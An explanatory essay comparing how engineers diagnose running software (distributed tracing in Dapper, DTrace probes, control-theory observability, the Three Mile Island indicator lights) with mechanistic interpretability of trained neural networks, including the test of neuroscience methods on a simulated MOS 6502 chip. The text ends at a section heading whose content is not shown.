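# Can deep learning systems be explained? Instrumentation, learned weights and the evidence from interpretability

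## What there is to explain in a trained network

Deep learning produces software by automatically adjusting a large set of numbers instead of having a person write rules. People who build and study these systems disagree about whether anyone can explain them. Some point out that engineers already understand large software systems by measuring them while they run, without reading most of the code, and expect the same approach to work on neural networks. Others reply that engineers know where to attach instruments in ordinary software because people designed and named its parts, while the numbers in a trained network correspond to nothing a person could name.

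Both sides start from something true. In *systems that defy understanding*, Nelson Elhage draws on years of infrastructure work at the payments company Stripe. Elhage found that in a sprawling codebase, adding a log line and watching what happens often works better than reasoning from the source. The other side starts from how networks are made. Chris Olah, a pioneer of research into the insides of neural networks, explained in the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* that ordinary software goes from a design document to source code to a compiled program, while training goes straight from an objective to a finished set of numbers, without producing anything like source code.

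### The program, the weights and a single run

The program that produces a network can be very short. Karpathy's *microgpt* presents a single file of 200 lines of plain Python that defines, trains and runs a small GPT, a kind of language model that writes text one piece, or token, at a time. The file contains the full algorithm, and in Karpathy's words "everything else is just efficiency." The model is trained on a list of 32,000 names to predict the next character of a name from the characters so far. Its tokens are the 26 letters and one marker for the boundary of a name.

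Training starts from random numbers. At each step the program takes one name, has the network assign a probability to every possible next character, measures the error, and slightly adjusts each number in the direction that would have reduced the error. The Daily Compress' *microgpt* (2026), a digest of Karpathy's post, reports that 1,000 such steps reduce the error from about 3.3 to about 2.37. On this logarithmic scale, 3.3 corresponds to guessing at random among 27 characters, which gives the right one a probability of under 4%, and 2.37 corresponds to a probability of about 9%.

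Training sets the network's weights, the numbers that determine what it computes. Of this network's 4,192 weights, 432 turn characters into vectors (lists of numbers), 256 mark positions in the name, 1,024 are used in a mechanism called attention, 2,048 are used in its neurons, and 432 turn the final vector into a score for each character. Everything the network has learned about names is stored in these weights. Running the same 200 lines of code on a list of towns would produce different weights.

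Activations are the values the network computes while it processes a particular input. They vary with the input, unlike the weights, which stay fixed after training.

A person can understand every line of a deep learning program and still not know why the system behaves as it does. Elhage once spent months, on and off, debugging a program of about 200 lines that was supposed to learn the video game Pong. The bug was an off-by-one error in the code that fed frames to the network. It was hard to find partly because the network still learned for a while from the misaligned frames.

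### The residual stream and one neuron

GPT models, like most current AI assistants, are transformers. In a transformer, each token's vector is the starting value of a residual stream, a running vector at that token's position that every layer reads from and adds to. By 2021 Elhage was studying networks at the AI company Anthropic. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues published that year, describes the residual stream as a communication channel because it does no processing itself. The stream has 16 dimensions in Karpathy's model and hundreds in other small models, and it can have tens of thousands in large ones.

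A layer has two halves. Attention moves information from one position to another, which is how the guess for the letter after "mari" can depend on the "m". The other half, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately. With a rescaling step left out, the update that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give for each layer is a plain sum:

stream after the layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

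The final vector is therefore the original token vector plus everything the layers have added, and a researcher can take that sum apart term by term.

The MLP's share breaks down further, into neurons. A neuron here is one unit of the MLP, and it has a list of incoming weights, w_in, and a list of outgoing weights, w_out. If x is the vector it reads from the stream, the neuron computes

a = f(w_in · x)

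and adds a · w_out to the stream. The dot in w_in · x means multiplying matching entries and summing the results. The function f is simple and fixed in advance; a common choice, ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others alone. Most networks also add a constant inside f, which Elhage and colleagues absorb into the weights by giving x an extra entry that always equals one. Some newer models, Llama 3 among them, use a gated variant with more weights per neuron.

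In a made-up example, the stream has four dimensions, with x = (2, −1, 0.5, 3), and a neuron has w_in = (1, 0, −2, 0.5) and w_out = (0, 0.4, 0, −0.2). The products of x and w_in are 2, 0, −1 and 1.5, which sum to 2.5. ReLU leaves this unchanged, so the activation is a = 2.5. The neuron adds 2.5 · w_out = (0, 1, 0, −0.5), and the stream becomes (2, 0, 0.5, 2.5). If x is (−1, 2, 1, 1) instead, the sum is −2.5, ReLU returns zero, and the neuron adds nothing.

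Suppose this is the last layer and the network scores the letter "n" by multiplying the final stream by the weights (0.5, 2, 0, 1). On the first input, the score is 3.5. With the neuron's activation set to zero, the score is 2, so the neuron added 1.5 points to the score for "n" on that input.

Forcing the activation to zero is an ablation, which means switching a part off or replacing its value with zero or an average. Ablation is one kind of intervention, the general term for changing an internal value or part and observing the effect on the output. If the neuron were in an earlier layer, later layers would also use what it added, so the experimenter would have to rerun the rest of the network to see the full effect.

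### Open to inspection, without labels

Trained networks are usually called "black boxes". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, recalls that for decades the conventional wisdom was that they were inscrutable black boxes. The phrase has also reached legislators. Hyperdimensional, a newsletter on AI policy, quotes a US Senate roadmap suggesting that the opacity of some AI "may be unacceptable" where the law requires a clear understanding of an automated system.

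A black box is a device that one can test only from the outside. A commercial model is a black box to a customer who reaches it through a company's website, but not to anyone who holds the weights. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (Olah, 2021) compares studying an artificial network with studying a brain. A neuroscientist can record from only a limited number of neurons, through noise, in an animal that will die, and does not know the strengths of the connections. A researcher studying an artificial network can inspect all the weights, record every neuron on millions of inputs without noise, and return to the same neurons the next day.

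Researchers can change a network's activations as easily as they can read them. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) describes TransformerLens, a software library that lets researchers store, alter, remove or replace activations in the middle of a run. Olah's examples of ablation include an image generator that stopped drawing trees after researchers switched off certain neurons, and a game-playing agent that was made unable to see one particular enemy while its other skills stayed intact.

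Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, liken this position to that of a physicist who could see and move every atom at will. Understanding is still missing, and they locate the gap using the vision scientist David Marr's three levels of analysis: what a system's computation is for, what algorithm carries it out, and how the hardware implements the algorithm. People know essentially everything about the implementation of neural networks, which is matrix multiplication. The gap is in understanding the computation's purpose and its algorithm.

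The worked neuron is a small example of the gap. We know its eight weights exactly, and we know its effect on the score for "n". But we can't tell from the weights whether it responds to a preceding vowel, to the fourth position in a name, or to some mixture with no name in English, because what the weights mean depends on what the four dimensions of the stream represent, and nobody has labelled those.

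In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah compares a network's weights to a compiled program, its architecture to the machine that runs the program, and its activations to the machine's memory. A line such as y = x + 5 means little to a reader who doesn't know what x and y are. Someone reverse engineering a compiled program has no variable names to go by. Like someone studying a network, they must work out which parts of memory form a unit and then what each unit represents.

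A feature is the network counterpart of a variable. It is a property of the input or of the computation that the network represents internally. Olah admits that a satisfying definition is surprisingly hard to find. Defining features as properties that people can articulate excludes any that humans don't understand. If any function of the input counts, a "car and cat detector" is as much a feature as a car detector, though it seems to combine two separate things. Olah prefers to define features as the independent units into which a network's representation breaks down, but concedes that this definition is fuzzier.

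The simplest case would be one feature per neuron. For the concept "blue", Barez and colleagues describe a neuron whose activation is large whenever the word is "blue" and near zero otherwise, and raising or lowering that activation pushes the output towards or away from blue things. Many neurons are instead polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things. One proposed explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. A circuit is a set of connected parts (neurons, attention units, features) that researchers propose as the mechanism of one behaviour. The search for circuits and features is called mechanistic interpretability.

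### What an explanation might be an answer to

Suppose Karpathy's network receives "kare" and puts "n" at the top of its list. "Why?" can ask for at least three different things here.

One question is why the network produced this output. The answer is a trace of one run, showing what attention carried over from the "k" and the "r", which neurons were active, and how many points each of them added to the score for "n". Barez and colleagues call the search for such traces query-level circuit discovery.

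Someone seeking an explanation may also want to know what algorithm the network runs. The answer has to cover a whole class of inputs, because even a perfect trace for "kare" does not show whether the network uses the same parts for "hele". Researchers studying this question look for the smallest set of parts that reproduces a behaviour across a dataset.

Another question is why training produced that algorithm and not a different one. The answer depends on the list of names and on what happened during the 1,000 training steps. Some research on this question follows a network as it learns. Other research traces behaviour back to particular training examples, usually without examining the network's internal computation. For example, one could establish that the network writes "-en" because many names in the list end that way, without knowing which weights are responsible.

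Much of the disagreement over whether deep learning "can be explained" comes from confusing these questions. Logs and traces work best for explaining single events. Elhage's remark that "no one really understands why these deep learning systems work" came from struggling with Pong, where the problem was in training. Someone could accept that remark and still believe that a patient investigator can fully explain a given output.

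### Telling an explanation from a good story

A proposed explanation has to do more than sound right, whichever question it answers. One simple candidate for the network of names is that it predicts the next letter from the current letter alone, using a table of which letter usually follows. This is a reasonable idea, since Elhage and colleagues show that a transformer with no layers can at best approximate such a table.

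An explanation should predict new behaviour, so a description that fits only the examples it came from has failed. The table gives a prediction for every name, including names that nobody used to make it, and anyone can compare those predictions with the network's.

An explanation can forecast a network's outputs well and still misdescribe its computation, because two networks can give identical answers by different computations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish explanations that match only a model's outputs from those that also match its internal steps. A second test is therefore whether intervening on the named part has the stated effect. If the table fully describes the computation, a researcher should be able to replace whatever attention carries over from earlier letters with values from another name without changing the network's guess. If the guess changes, the table is at best a summary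 of what the network does. An explanation can pass this test and still be incomplete. Barez and colleagues give the example of refusal, where researchers found a single direction in a model's residual stream that steers it towards or away from refusing requests, but the model may also represent refusal elsewhere.

The weights themselves would pass both tests, because they are the network. They predict its behavior perfectly, and every intervention on them has the computed effect. So an explanation must also be much shorter than the thing it explains. Ayonrinde and Jaburi tie understanding to this kind of compression: a pendulum's equation and starting position replace an endless record of its positions. They add that brevity alone isn't enough, since a zip file is shorter than the original but no easier to follow. The letter table has 27 × 27 = 729 entries against 4,192 weights, a modest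 saving.

There is no agreement on how short an explanation of a network needs to be. Olah warns against expecting a short one for large models. He thinks the work will be at least as hard as reverse engineering a large, complicated compiled program, which people do eventually manage. The largest language models have hundreds of billions of weights, so an explanation a thousand times shorter than the list of weights would still contain hundreds of millions of items.

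## How engineers understand running systems they cannot read

Engineers have successfully measured running software. How far their success carries over to neural networks depends on what they measured and how much they already knew.

### Elhage's case for measuring

Elhage's argument, published on the blog Made of Bugs, begins with distributed systems, in which many machines share one job. One machine can crash while the rest keep running, and the network between them can lose, delay or reorder messages. Suppose a database machine crashes and the program using it hangs. An engineer can investigate the crash, or can ask why the program didn't give up after a few seconds and try a healthy machine. At Stripe, Elhage's instinct was to investigate such crashes. He read unfamiliar C++ code, searched logs and traced faults into the operating system. He found a fair number of bugs this way, but the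 work was slow, and he left many other failures unsolved.

These investigations were hard partly because even a simple service depends on a great deal of code that other people wrote. They were harder still when thousands of processes exchanged messages, because a failure might depend on the exact order in which a few messages arrived. Elhage came to think that engineers usually do better to make the whole system survive a crash, using time limits, retries and fallbacks. They can then replace the broken machine and investigate only if the problem recurs.

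He makes a similar case about "big balls of mud", a phrase he takes from a post by Will Larson. These are codebases that have grown so fast, under so many competing demands, that their design rules no longer hold. In Larson's example, all changes to the data are supposed to pass through one permanent log, but a few bypass it for speed, and two products got an exception so they could launch on time. Anyone who relies on the rule while reading one part of the code will draw wrong conclusions about the rest.

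Suppose a programmer has left the comment "this can never happen" in such a codebase. To confirm it by reading, an engineer would have to check every route by which the program could reach that line. Elhage would add code that logs an event whenever the program gets there, release the new version and wait. A single event refutes the comment. The absence of events is weaker evidence, but its strength can be calculated. If a million requests produce no events, and future requests resemble them, the true rate is below about three in a million with 95% confidence, because any higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of producing none. That is good enough for most maintenance work, but much less reassuring if an attacker is searching for the one request in a billion that reaches the line.

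Elhage's deep learning bug fits this argument less obviously, because he did measure the Pong program. He kept adding metrics and went through the weights and their updates step by step, looking for the first moment something went wrong. None of this located the bug, which he found mostly by accident. As a newcomer to the field, he presumably had little idea what the measurements should have looked like in a working run.

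He later settled on an approach that relies more on experiment than on instruments. He starts with the simplest version that works and changes one thing at a time, so that any failure points to the latest change. He also puts strict checks on the code that feeds in the data, because that part is ordinary software. This is sound advice for getting a network to train, but someone could follow it perfectly and still not know what the trained network does inside.

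Elhage does not conclude that reading is obsolete. He wrote the post as a follow-up to Made of Bugs' *Computers can be understood*. *Computers can be understood* argues that a determined person can answer essentially any question about a computer. Software comes in layers, each mostly deterministic and explicable in terms of the layer below. No one understands all the layers of a modern web application, but a person can understand any one of them as deeply as a problem requires. Elhage describes engineers who can work backwards from a single crash report. They might see that a field is empty, find that only three places in the code set it, and work out that only two of those could have been passed an empty value. Engineers on Sun's Solaris operating system told him they aimed to find the cause of every crash of its core, the kernel, from one report.

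In the same post, Elhage concedes that the habit of understanding everything can get in the way of finishing a job. He once refused to follow a tutorial for a small task on Amazon's cloud and ended up with 30 pages of documentation open and nothing working. He thinks experienced engineers learn to combine the two approaches. They use their understanding of a system to choose what to measure, then use the measurements to correct that understanding.

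### Logs, metrics and traces

A log is a list of individual events with their times. A metric is a running total or average, such as requests per second or the share of requests that fail. Metrics take little storage and are good at showing that something has changed, but they don't include the individual events. Logs do, but each machine writes its own log, and in a busy system every log mixes together thousands of unrelated requests.

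Google ran into this problem with web search. *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010) describes how one server may pass a search to hundreds of others, and to separate services for spelling, advertisements, images and news. Different teams wrote these services and changed them from week to week. An engineer could see that searches had become slow but not which service was responsible, and the paper reports that even the most experienced engineers routinely guessed wrong.

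Dapper solves the problem by labelling each request, when it arrives, with a trace identifier, a 64-bit number that is almost certainly unique. It records each piece of work on that request as a span, with a readable name, its own identifier, the identifier of the span that called it (its parent), a start time and an end time. When one server calls another, the tracing code sends the identifiers with the call, and the second server stores its record under the same trace. A collector later gathers the spans that share a trace identifier and uses the parent identifiers to rebuild the tree of calls.

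An invented example shows how an engineer uses such a tree. A request that usually takes about 160 milliseconds has taken 900, and its trace contains five spans:

| Span | Called by | Start (ms) | End (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front end | – | 0 | 900 |
| Spelling | Front end | 10 | 60 |
| Search | Front end | 10 | 890 |
| Index | Search | 20 | 70 |
| Storage | Search | 75 | 870 |

Storage accounts for most of the delay. The front end spent only 20 milliseconds on its own work and waited for the search service from millisecond 10 to millisecond 890. Of those 880 milliseconds, the search service spent 795 waiting for storage, 50 waiting for the index and 35 on its own work. The spelling service ran alongside the search and finished long before it, so making the spelling service faster would not shorten the delay.

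That still doesn't explain why storage was slow. Sigelman and colleagues acknowledge that Dapper is good at finding the slow part of a system but often can't identify the root cause, for example when a request is slow because others were queued ahead of it. Programmers can add their own notes to a span. Suppose the storage team's note shows that the request waited 740 milliseconds in a queue and took 45 to process, with the remaining 10 spent on the network. Without the queue, the whole request would have taken 900 − 740 = 160 milliseconds, which is the usual time.

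The engineer now counts the requests that reached storage during that minute and groups them by sender. Of the 12,000 requests, 11,000 came from a reporting job scheduled for the middle of the day. The engineer pauses the job, and new traces show requests taking around 160 milliseconds. Pausing the job is an intervention, and its result rules out the possibility that the job and the delay merely happened at the same time.

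Tracing can itself slow a system down. When Google traced every request on a search cluster, average response time rose by 16.3%. Tracing one request in 16 reduced the increase to 2.1%, which was within measurement error, and Google's first production version traced one in 1,024. Whether that is enough depends on the traffic. If a fault affects one request in 10,000, a service handling 10,000 requests a second would capture an example about every 17 minutes, but a service handling ten a second would capture one around every 12 days. Google was therefore moving to a scheme that samples quiet services more heavily.

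Dapper also benefited from Google's unusually uniform software. Nearly all of the company's programs communicated through the same library, so Dapper's engineers could add their tracing code there once. The code was under 1,000 lines in C++ and under 800 in Java. Of thousands of applications, only 73 needed some manual work to pass the identifiers along. Rival "black-box" systems used statistics instead of identifiers to infer which messages belonged together. They worked with more kinds of software, but they needed more data and were less precise. Researchers tracing a computation inside a language model also have no request identifiers to follow.

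### Probes in a running system

Dapper took measurements at places that someone had chosen in advance. DTrace, a tool built at Sun Microsystems for Solaris, lets an engineer choose the places while the system is running. *Dynamic Instrumentation of Production Systems* (Cantrill, Shapiro and Leventhal, 2004) reports that even a small Solaris machine has about 30,000 points in the kernel where DTrace can attach a probe. Each probe has a four-part name for the method of measurement, the module, the function and the event. A probe has no effect on the running program while it is off. When someone switches it on, DTrace replaces an instruction in the program with a jump to its own code, records what the engineer asked for, and returns to the program.

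With so many probes, it is hard to decide what to leave out. An engineer can attach a condition to a DTrace probe so that it records only calls from a certain program. DTrace can also total the results as they arrive, for example by counting calls per program.

Cantrill and colleagues used these features on a sluggish server in Colorado that ran the desktops of about 170 people. An ordinary monitoring tool showed a high rate of cross-calls, in which work on one processor triggers work on another. The investigators then asked a series of narrower questions, each with its own short script:

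- Which program caused the cross-calls? Almost all came from the X server, the program that draws each user's screen.
- What was it doing at the time? It was releasing blocks of memory, thousands of times a second across the machine.
- Did all the X servers behave this way? Six of them had requested memory between 1,684 and 1,948 times each while the script ran, and none of the others more than 68 times.
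- Why did they need the memory? The list of active functions was the same every time and showed that they were creating temporary images.
- Who was asking for the images? A stock ticker had 6,399 requests to its name, and the next program on the list had 549.

The ticker was creating and destroying a resource-intensive graphics object 100 times a second. When the investigators stopped the six running copies, cross-calls fell by 64%. The fault had been hard to find because the ticker did very little itself but caused other programs to do the work, and the usual tools attributed the work to those programs.

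The investigators had not read all of the code involved, but they knew a good deal about it. They identified the ticker because they knew that an X server handles one request at a time and then wakes the program that sent it, so whichever program woke just after a memory request had probably caused it. They also knew, as "any X programmer" would, that the graphics object was resource-intensive. The DTrace paper acknowledges that although its automatic probes on function entries and exits cover nearly the whole kernel, using them well requires knowing the kernel's code. Sun's programmers therefore also marked more than 150 places by hand, to provide probes with "semantic meaning".

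### When readings determine the state

Engineers took the word "observability" from control theory, where Rudolf Kálmán had given it an exact meaning. In software it refers loosely to how many questions one can answer from the available data. Kálmán's version concerns a system that changes over time according to

x′ = Ax
y = Cx

Here x is the state, a list of n quantities, and x′ is the rate at which each quantity changes. The matrix A gives those rates for any state. The instruments show only y, which depends on x through the matrix C. The system is observable if someone who knows A and C can work out x by watching y.

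Watching y over time helps because its rates of change give more equations for the unknown state x. The current reading equals Cx, its rate of change is Cx′, which equals CAx, and the rate of change of that is CA²x. Stacking the rows of C, CA, CA² and so on up to CAⁿ⁻¹ gives one matrix, and higher powers of A would add no further independent rows. The state can be recovered if and only if this matrix has rank n, which means that n of its rows are linearly independent.

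Picture two leaking water tanks on a single scale, which shows only their combined weight. The left tank loses 10% of its contents per minute and the right tank 20%, so A has −0.1 and −0.2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Then

C = (1, 1)
CA = (−0.1, −0.2)

Neither row is a multiple of the other, so the rank is 2 and the system passes. If the scale reads 50 kg and the reading is falling by 7 kg a minute, the two weights must add up to 50, and 0.1 times the left weight plus 0.2 times the right one must equal 7. The only solution is 30 kg on the left and 20 kg on the right.

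If both tanks leak at 10% a minute, CA becomes (−0.1, −0.1), which is C multiplied by −0.1. The rank is then 1, so the system fails the test. The scale reads 50 kg and falls by 5 kg a minute whether the water is split 30 to 20 or 5 to 45. Watching the scale for longer would not distinguish the two cases, so the engineer would need another instrument.

Even the case that passes depends on knowing the leak rates. Suppose the right tank now loses 30% a minute, but the engineer still believes it loses 20%. With 30 kg in the left tank and 20 kg in the right, the reading falls by 9 kg a minute. Using the old rate, the engineer would calculate 10 kg on the left and 40 kg on the right. Both figures look reasonable and add up to 50, so the engineer could not detect the mistake from this calculation alone.

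A trained network is trivially observable in Kálmán's sense, because anyone who has the weights can record every activation directly. Networks must therefore be hard to explain for some other reason. The numbers in a residual stream come without labels, whereas the engineer with the tanks knew from the start that the first number meant kilograms of water in the left tank.

### What the designers supply

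Most descriptions engineers use come from the people who built the system. In the invented trace, "storage" was a useful answer because a team had built a storage service, named it and given it one job. The calls between services went through defined interfaces, so it was obvious where to start and stop timing them. The reporting job had an intended schedule, so the engineer could tell it was running at the wrong time. The engineer could also recognize 900 milliseconds as slow because they knew that 160 was normal.

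Neural networks have some of the features that help engineers understand other running systems. People design the architecture, and the boundaries between layers, between token positions, and between attention and the MLP are natural places to take measurements. In DTrace's terms, a network has the automatic probes on every function but lacks the ones that programmers mark by hand. The correct output is usually known too, at least in training, where it might be the next letter of a name. But nobody has a specification for the values in between, so an investigator can see that a neuron's activation is 2.5 without knowing whether it should be.

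The names designers choose can also mislead. In March 1979, a relief valve on a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania opened as intended to release pressure. It should have closed within seconds, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. According to the Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island*, the indicator light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the signal to close the valve. The operators thought it meant the valve was closed. The plant had added this light after the valve stuck open in an earlier incident.

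The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) lists the missing position indicator among the root causes and calls the "command to close" signal an inadequate proxy. The light was not faulty. The command and the valve's position normally agree, so years of correct readings would not have revealed that it showed only the command. They differ only when the valve fails, and that is when operators need to know the valve's position.

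A second reading misled the operators, as the changed leak rate had misled the engineer with the tanks. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) explains that no instrument showed whether water covered the reactor core, because the vessel was always full in normal operation. The operators judged this from the water level in the pressurizer, a connected tank. During the accident, steam forming in the reactor pushed water into the pressurizer, so the level there rose while the core was being uncovered. The operators feared that the system was overfilling, so they cut the emergency water supply from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The Kemeny Commission concluded that if they had left the supply alone, the core would not have been damaged, even with the valve stuck open.

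The control room did contain evidence that the valve was open. The pipe below it reached 285°F, and one emergency procedure gave 200°F as the sign of an open valve. But a small leak usually kept the pipe hot, so the operators discounted the reading. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the operators had no way to silence the unimportant ones. They lacked a direct reading of the valve's position, and more of the instruments they already had would hardly have helped. The NRC afterwards called for a direct reading of the valve's position in every plant's control room.

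An engineer can check such a light by looking at the valve, but someone who labels an internal reading of a network "refusal" or "blue" has nothing comparable to look at and has to test the label in other ways. Researchers have tested neuroscience's methods by applying them to a microprocessor, whose workings they already knew.

### Understanding through design and outcomes

Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, gives a different reply to the worry about black boxes. He argues that the inside of a software system matters less than people think, because one can always understand the system through its design or its outcomes. The design can be studied to learn what the makers wanted, which alternatives they considered, why they rejected them and how they tested the result. To study outcomes, one compares the system's inputs with its outputs and their effects on people. Someone also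 decided that the system was fit for its purpose, and one can ask that person why. Kroll therefore thinks that "inscrutable" describes who withholds information from whom, and that it is a mistake to apply the word to the technology. He explicitly includes machine learning in this argument.

His best example is COMPAS, a risk score that American courts use in bail decisions. The news organisation ProPublica compared scores with later arrests and found that COMPAS wrongly rated Black arrestees as high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Other researchers then showed that this gap follows mathematically from the difference in arrest rates between the groups and the designers' requirement that a given score mean the same level of risk for everyone. Neither ProPublica nor the researchers needed to trace how the program computed a score.

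The part of the argument about outcomes applies well to learned systems. Anyone with access can feed inputs to a neural network and examine what it does, and this is the most important evidence for many decisions about whether to use one. But ProPublica had a single clear outcome to check, whether the person was arrested again, and no single outcome covers everything people ask of a general-purpose chatbot. Like Elhage's silent log line, tests of outputs also support conclusions only about inputs similar to those someone has tried. Kroll accepts that audits may not uncover a system's full mechanism.

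The part about design applies less well to trained networks. In conventional software, the design documents describe both what the program is for and, roughly, the steps it takes. A trained network's design record covers its purpose but not the steps it learned. For Karpathy's network, which was trained on names, the 200 lines of code and the list of names are a complete record of the design. A reader can use them to answer many of Kroll's questions, including what the network is for and which data shaped it, but can't tell from them whether the network predicts the next letter from the current letter alone or also uses the earlier ones.

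Kroll concedes that learned systems are "difficult to understand at a mechanistic level". But he calls the barrier illusory because the people in charge chose to deploy a system they had not properly validated, which he would treat as malpractice. This is a convincing argument about responsibility, and it doesn't depend on anyone reading the weights. It doesn't explain what algorithm the network runs, though Kroll would say that in many cases nobody needs to know.

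Kroll gives the example of a lender's model that might learn that well-dressed applicants tend to repay their loans. It would do well on past data but fail as soon as applicants learned to dress up, and Kroll says that a proper review should reject it. Because clothing is an input that can be varied separately, a reviewer could catch the problem from the outside by changing only the clothes in an application. If the model instead relies on a feature it computes from many inputs, there may be no way to change that feature alone from the outside, and the reviewer has to look for it among the activations. Kroll noted in 2018 that how to test machine learning systems from the inside was "far from settled".

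### When measuring leads to understanding

The successful diagnoses and the failures at Three Mile Island and in the Pong program suggest that measuring a system leads to understanding under these conditions:

1. The investigator has a question that a reading could answer either way. "Does the program ever reach this line?" is such a question. Elhage's search through the Pong program for anything unusual was not.
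2. Someone has checked what each reading stands for, including in the abnormal conditions where it will matter most.
3. There is a normal or correct value to compare the reading with. For a network's outputs there often is one, but for its activations there usually isn't.
4. The readings can tell the competing explanations apart. With two tanks leaking at the same rate, a single scale could not.
5. The investigator can connect the readings that belong to one event. This took Google a purpose-built system, but it is easy in a neural network, where a researcher can record a whole run.
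6. The cases measured include the kind that matters, which is difficult if the behaviour is rare or if someone is trying to trigger it.
7. Taking the measurement leaves the system's behaviour more or less as it was.
8. The investigator can change the suspected cause and see whether the predicted effect follows, as Cantrill and colleagues did when they stopped the stock tickers. In a network this is easy to do to a neuron, and harder to do to a concept until someone has found where the network represents it.

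## Testing the instruments where the answer is known

Researchers who doubt a method for explaining neural networks can try it on a system that people already understand. They need to check whether the method finds a mechanism that is there, and also whether it finds nothing when there is none. The second check is necessary because a method that always reported a mechanism would pass the first.

### Three video games on a simulated chip

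In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried the standard methods of neuroscience on the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. Another team had stripped the casing from real chips, photographed the silicon under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors (electrically controlled switches) connect. The resulting simulator was exact enough to run commercial games. Jonas and Kording simulated ten seconds each of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. The simulator was too slow for anyone to play, so the chip only started each game up.

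The researchers knew every connection in the chip, could record the state of every transistor at every moment without noise, and could break any part. In these respects the chip is more like an artificial neural network than like a brain. The researchers also knew what a good explanation of the chip looks like, because universities teach how processors work. The processor fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it, and the decoded signals switch on other units, such as the registers that hold numbers or the arithmetic unit that adds them. The adder is made of logic gates, which are made of transistors.

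To imitate a brain lesion, Jonas and Kording disabled one transistor at a time by forcing it permanently on, then checked whether the game still drew its first frame. For 1,565 transistors this made no difference. Another 1,560 stopped all three games, 200 stopped two, and 186 stopped exactly one. (The published counts add up to one transistor too many.)

One of those 186 transistors could be needed to start Donkey Kong but not Pitfall and still do the same job in both games. Suppose it helps to carry a one from one binary digit to the next during addition. If Pitfall's start-up code never adds two numbers that need this carry, Pitfall starts normally without the transistor, while Donkey Kong may crash. The lesion result is causal and repeatable, but the label "Donkey Kong transistor" would be wrong.

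Neuroscientists also look for what a cell responds to. Jonas and Kording treated a transistor switching from off to on as a neuron firing, and compared each transistor's firing rate with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors fired much more at a certain brightness, with curves like those in papers on vision. The paper shows five of them, and none is directly involved in setting pixel brightness. The correlation probably arose because the games went through different stages, which changed both the picture and the chip's activity.

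The next test measured correlations among 64 transistors in the first 100 milliseconds of Space Invaders. Most pairs were almost uncorrelated, yet a model that assumed independence failed badly at predicting how many transistors would switch together. Both results can hold because weak correlations add up. If 64 units have equal variance and every pair has a correlation of 0.05, the variance of their total is 1 + 63 × 0.05 = 4.15 times what it would be for independent units. Neuroscientists have found the same pattern in real neurons and hoped it would reveal how neurons interact, but the chip produces it with very simple interactions.

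Another method, Granger causality, tests whether one region's past activity improves predictions of a second region's activity beyond what the second region's own past allows. It correctly indicated that the registers influence the accumulator, where the chip keeps the results of its arithmetic. In Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers, and in Donkey Kong it falsely indicated communication between two independent parts of the decoder.

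The last analysis approximated the activity of all the transistors together as a mixture of six patterns over time. Jonas and Kording chose six by hand because it gave the most interpretable results. They compared the patterns with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. Some patterns followed the two phases of the chip's clock, and one followed the signal that switches between reading from memory and writing to it. These signals are real and important, but someone who had never heard of a processor would learn only that some activity repeats regularly and some switches between two states.

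Even the complete wiring diagram, the chip's nearest equivalent to a network's weights, did not help much. A program that grouped transistors by their connections found several types, although the chip physically has only one. None of these analyses pointed to the cycle of fetching, decoding and executing instructions.

Jonas and Kording acknowledge that the experiment gave the methods a poor chance. A game uses nearly every processor operation at once, start-up exercises only a narrow range of the processor's states, and the analyses came from textbooks. The study therefore doesn't prove that data cannot explain a chip, but it is better evidence that these analyses yield respectable-looking results whether or not anyone is getting closer to the answer.

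### What an engineer would have measured

The model for the chip study was a 2002 essay by the biologist Yuri Lazebnik, which asked whether a biologist could fix a radio. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (Brown, 2014) retells it. An engineer traces the radio's components and draws a circuit diagram that someone could use to build another radio. A biologist takes a hundred radios, removes one transistor from each and reports a statistically significant buzzing. After many such experiments the biologist has a diagram of boxes and arrows, but nobody could build a radio from it.

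Brown, who trained in both engineering and neuroscience, also tells a story about neuroscientists who find a computer. One films the heat it gives off and discovers that opening a file involves a network of processor, memory and disk. Another puts an electrode into the arithmetic circuits, finds a spot that responds to certain numbers and announces the discovery of a "number area". They even learn to diagnose broken disk controllers from heat patterns, by comparing 25 healthy computers with 25 faulty ones, but they still have no idea how a computer works.

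Brown doesn't dismiss such research, which in biology has produced most of the drugs on the market, but complains that neuroscience has many effects and no shared theory to derive them from. Brown wants experiments that could refute a specific mechanism, and wants every neuroscientist to be able to read a mathematical model.

An engineer would have run a program that does one thing, such as adding two numbers over and over, instead of the games. Jonas and Kording suggest that lesions would have been more informative this way. Suppose the engineer suspects that a certain wire carries a one from the second binary digit to the third, and holds that wire at zero. In binary, 3 + 1 is 011 + 001, which should give 100, or 4. Without the carry, the chip gives 000. It still gets 4 + 1 and 1 + 1 right, because neither needs that carry. The engineer can predict the result for every pair of numbers.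 It will be 4 too low whenever the values of their last two binary digits add up to four or more, and correct otherwise. If the predictions hold, few other explanations of what the wire does would fit the results.

The engineer, however, knew to look for an adder. Jonas and Kording say that better theories would have helped them most obviously in this way, because if they had known that the chip contained adders, they could have searched for one. No textbook lists the parts behind most of what a language model does.

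### Transformers with a known program inside

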